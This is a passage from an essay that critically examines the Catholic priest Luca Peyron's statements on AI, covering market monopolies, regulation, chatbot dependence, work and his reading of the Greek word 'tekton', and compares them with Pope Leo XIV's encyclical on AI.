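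Legal rights do not depend on the ability to feel. Peyron, a former trade mark consultant, knows that companies own trade marks and go to court although they feel nothing. A parliament could give machines some legal standing for convenience without supposing that they suffer. Peyron presumably means the dignity of persons rather than legal rights.

His certainty is surprising because, one answer earlier, he had refused to sort robotics into advantages and threats. He called that either/or thinking, whereas Catholic theology is always both/and (*et-et*). Christians believe that Christ is fully human and fully divine in one person, and Peyron takes this as a model for holding apparent opposites together. He had told Scanni much the same in 2021, with analog and digital among his examples. (The English text has him calling for an "exclusionary either/or decision", but the next sentence makes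 sense only if he was rejecting one.)

Peyron can consistently say that humans and machines differ in kind, because the doctrine unites Christ's two natures while keeping them distinct. But the doctrine gives no rule for deciding which pairs to join and which to keep apart. Some technologies may be bad ideas, and both/and thinking is not much help in identifying them.

Peyron judges a robot by the purpose for which people build it. He would set no limits on research, only on its results, which must respect human dignity. The purpose test works for a tool that does what its maker intended. But AI developers cannot count on that, which is why the technical field of alignment tries to get systems to pursue the goals their developers meant. People can build a system for a good purpose and still lose control of it. It is also hard to separate research from its results when the research produces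 a file that anyone can copy.

Peyron does not discuss loss of control, catastrophic risk or alignment in any of the interviews, talks and articles described so far. His interviewers did not ask about them, and he may have covered them in newspaper columns or lectures.

### Who should steer the technology?

When Scanni suggested in 2021 that a tiny elite of businesses controlled the leading technologies, Peyron called this a fact more than a risk. He wanted "a shared culture" and a clear idea of the future rather than stricter regulation, and said that maximising profit is only a means to some higher value. He recommended reviving the "civil economy", an eighteenth-century Italian school of thought that saw the market as a form of mutual help. Antonio Sacco, writing in the same journal issue as Corbini, has a similar but more practical idea. He wants cooperative ventures in AI so that more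 people share in directing it.

In 2024 Peyron went further and called state control an idea suited to nineteenth-century society. He said that a few "super monopolists" now govern the transition and direct people's thinking with their algorithms. He hoped that a focused and informed public would change this, because private companies adapt to the market.

This is probably his weakest argument about AI. If companies can direct what people think, they can also influence their own reputations, so public opinion is hardly an independent check. Market pressure also comes from customers, who are often not the people at risk. When a bank buys software to score loan applications, the bank is the customer, and a rejected applicant has no say in the choice.

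Peyron gave a good example of market failure to Gente Veneta, the weekly of the Venice diocese. He said some companies hand 90 to 95 per cent of their processes to outside software, often American or Chinese, which gives them a "hidden partner". An insurer might pay 100 for a licence today. Once it has retired everyone who can assess damage without the software, the supplier can raise the price to 10,000, and the insurer must pay or close. By then the insurer may be unable to leave the supplier even if it fully understands its position.

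Peyron proposes "boutique" AI, which smaller European firms would commission for particular problems in their own line of business. That could reduce their dependence on large technology companies, but many tailor-made systems run on a large company's model, so a firm using one would still depend on that company. A firm would do better with a model it can run on its own machines.

By the end of 2025 he sounded less trusting of companies. He told AgenSIR that algorithms that influence mental processes need criteria of responsibility, as medicine does, and that economic logic alone cannot protect the vulnerable. He also called public data a question of sovereignty.

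Peyron's view of regulation seems to have changed little since 2021. He objects to relying on law alone, and his chapter of that year proposed using Catholic ideas about life and work to guide how society governs technology. The Gente Veneta interview has no date, but it mentions national AI laws alongside the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject. Italy passed its own law in September 2025, so the two interviews are probably close in time. In Gente Veneta, Peyron said that such laws risk being old at birth, or useless without a culture to support them, and that it is "madness" to think a rule can make up for a missing culture. His view of companies has changed more. In 2024 he had expected them to follow an informed public.

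He has a point about laws becoming outdated. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. Yet his own comparisons support more law than he seems to want. He compares using AI without understanding it to driving without a licence, and algorithms to medicine. States require people to pass a test before they drive, and they approve drugs before companies sell them, without waiting for the public to understand how the drugs work.

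Pope Leo XIV has since taken up these questions in *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical, or major papal letter, on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican presented it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentazione della Lettera Enciclica “Magnifica Humanitas” del Santo Padre Leone XIV* (2026). No published response from Peyron has turned up. He probably spoke about the encyclical, though, because he was due to address the Catholic doctors in Saluzzo on AI seventeen days after the presentation.

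Peyron and Leo hold similar views on responsibility. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Stop AI* quotes Leo's warning against letting an algorithm select who is worthy when nobody bears responsibility for the judgement, and his statement that "we cannot consider AI to be morally neutral". Peyron had told AgenSIR that technology is not neutral because it incorporates values, and had told Scanni that responsibility "leaves no room for delegation". LaPresse's *AI, Papa Leone XIV avverte* (2026) reported that Leo returned to the theme that September, when he urged people not to delegate decisions of conscience to algorithms. These similarities do not show that either man influenced the other.

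Peyron and Leo seem to differ more over government. In August 2026 Leo said the world needs political authority guided by conscience, as well as human wisdom and innovation directed by charity, according to AgenSIR's *Leone XIV* (2026). In his 2024 answer, Peyron had given political authority a very small role.

### The idol that speaks

Peyron also told AgenSIR that with generative AI "the idol is no longer mute". He gave no reference, but the phrase recalls Psalm 115, which mocks idols that have mouths but cannot speak. In the Bible, an idol is an object that people make and then treat as more than an object. The image therefore fits his view that machines are objects, because the danger comes from how people behave towards them. The psalm also says that those who make idols become like them, which is close to what he had told Dotti about technology changing people as they use it.

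He is most convincing when he warns that people who use a chatbot in a field they do not know can easily believe that they know it. Peyron recalled that patients had already misdiagnosed themselves with search engines, and he thinks the new tools are more dangerous. He compares using them this way to driving without a licence. The comparison may be too mild, since a bad driver usually finds out quickly, while someone with a plausible wrong answer may never learn of the mistake.

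He also worries that teenagers will become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that is always available, never judges them and never causes conflict. This is plausible, because friends disagree and are sometimes busy, and a young person has to learn to cope with that. But Peyron cites no studies and does not say how common such dependence is. The encyclical contains a similar warning. NPR's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity* (2026) quotes it on chatbots that offer advice, friendship and even love, "creating the illusion of a relationship" for lonely and anxious people. Leo also grants in the encyclical that chatbots' words can sometimes be helpful. Peyron says little about that possibility in these interviews, although both/and thinking ought to allow for it.

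He also worries about institutions delegating judgement. Courts, hospitals and public offices are adopting AI quickly, he said, often without the technical and cultural awareness they need, and an administration may use AI as an excuse not to reform. He suspects that the stakes are geopolitical, because companies offer almost free access to tools that lose them a lot of money. Governments do care about AI, but low prices are poor evidence of geopolitical stakes. Companies often sell at a loss to win customers and raise prices later, as the software supplier does in his insurance example.

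Peyron is far more optimistic about work. When Gente Veneta asked him about 37 layoffs announced by InvestCloud in Marghera, near Venice, he said AI was an excuse for something else. He thinks AI removes bureaucracy rather than jobs and could "sweep away mediocrity". For example, a nurse who no longer has to split pills can spend that time with patients. This depends on the hospital keeping the nurse and not giving her more patients, and Peyron does not say why it would do so. His argument also assumes that machines will do only repetitive tasks, but they already do other kinds of work.

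His remedy for most of these dangers is education, which he distinguishes from training. Training teaches a child to use an algorithm, while education also teaches the child to stop using it and go back to handling real things, because he thinks manual activity builds ways of thinking that digital tools cannot replace. This is sensible advice for a primary school, and fairly easy to follow. It is harder to apply at home, because Peyron also says that young people turn to algorithms for lack of adult role models, and those same adults would have to do the educating. He hopes that parishes and other communities can help by giving people places to listen and talk.

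Peyron rejects the idea that any of this is inevitable and thinks every generation can rethink its relationship with technology. This is more plausible for people's habits than for the tools themselves, but he seems to want a change of habits for children.

### A "prophetic anthropology"

On 17 June 2025 Leo told the Italian bishops that a person "is not a system of algorithms". In his response for SIR, Peyron said that ethics was not enough. Besides warning of risks and providing criteria for governing technology, he said, the Church should offer what he called prophecy and a profound anthropology, meaning the theological study of what a human being is in relation to God. He had made a milder version of the point to Dotti four years earlier, saying that people expected moralising from the Church and were surprised to get ideas about the human being, politics and the economy.

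This is a good argument, because a code of ethics that forbids a company to deceive people or make them dependent has to assume some idea of what a good human life is. If nobody discusses that idea, engineers and advertisers will probably settle it by default. Still, a hospital manager deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system needs to know its error rate and who answers for its mistakes. Peyron's anthropology may explain why those questions matter, but it won't provide the answers, so most of the work is still left to ethics and law.

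It is also unclear how far people outside the Church could share this anthropology. Peyron said that even those who do not believe Christ was divine can share in the heritage of his humanity. He added that Christ cannot be divided, so proclaiming his humanity means proclaiming the whole Gospel. A non-believer who accepted the first statement might feel misled by the second.

When the interviewer asked for a concrete example, Peyron replied that Matthew's Gospel calls Jesus "maker of technology". He said that the Church had scarcely explored this title and that it takes on new meaning when machines imitate humans.

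In Matthew 13:55 the people of Nazareth ask whether Jesus is the son of the *tekton*, so the word describes Joseph, not Jesus. Mark 6:3 applies it to Jesus himself. Bible Hub's *5045. tektón* gives the Greek of both verses. The Theology of Work Bible Commentary's *Jesus the Builder (Mark 6:1-6)* notes that Mark 6:3 is the only verse in the Bible that directly states his trade. Peyron could correct the slip by citing Mark instead of Matthew.

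The translation is harder to defend. English Bibles have said "carpenter" since the sixteenth century, which may be too narrow, since Campbell (2005), in *What Was Jesus' Occupation?*, quotes dictionaries that also allow a joiner, a builder or any craftsman. Etymology gives Peyron some support, because *tekton* is related to *techne*, the Greek word for craft or skill from which the first half of "technology" comes. Dallas Theological Seminary's *Tekton, Carpenter, Artisan* makes the same connection but explains that the Greek words referred to artisans, not to machines and gadgets. SIR also published the interview in Italian, so a translator may have sharpened Peyron's phrase. But his point about machines that imitate humans depends on the modern meaning, which *tekton* does not have.

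The word is not a title either. In Mark, Jesus's neighbours use it when they take offence at him, because they cannot believe that a local workman has become a great teacher. Peyron had made a similar leap with Scanni, when he said that the Hebrew word for "glory" also means responsibility. Its root meaning is weight, and a preacher may fairly move from weight to responsibility, but that is an interpretation, not a definition. The verse in Mark does support the more modest idea that Christians who believe God lived as a craftsman have reason to respect people who make things, but it has little bearing on machines that imitate people.

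In the same journal issue as Corbini, Alberto Nigra found that the Greek Church Fathers used *technologia* mostly about language, and in a negative sense. But they used rhetorical techniques themselves, and Nigra draws from them a double test of judgement and good use. The Fathers' suspicion of skill with words applies to chatbots more directly than Joseph's trade does, and Nigra's test is close to the discernment that Peyron already recommends.
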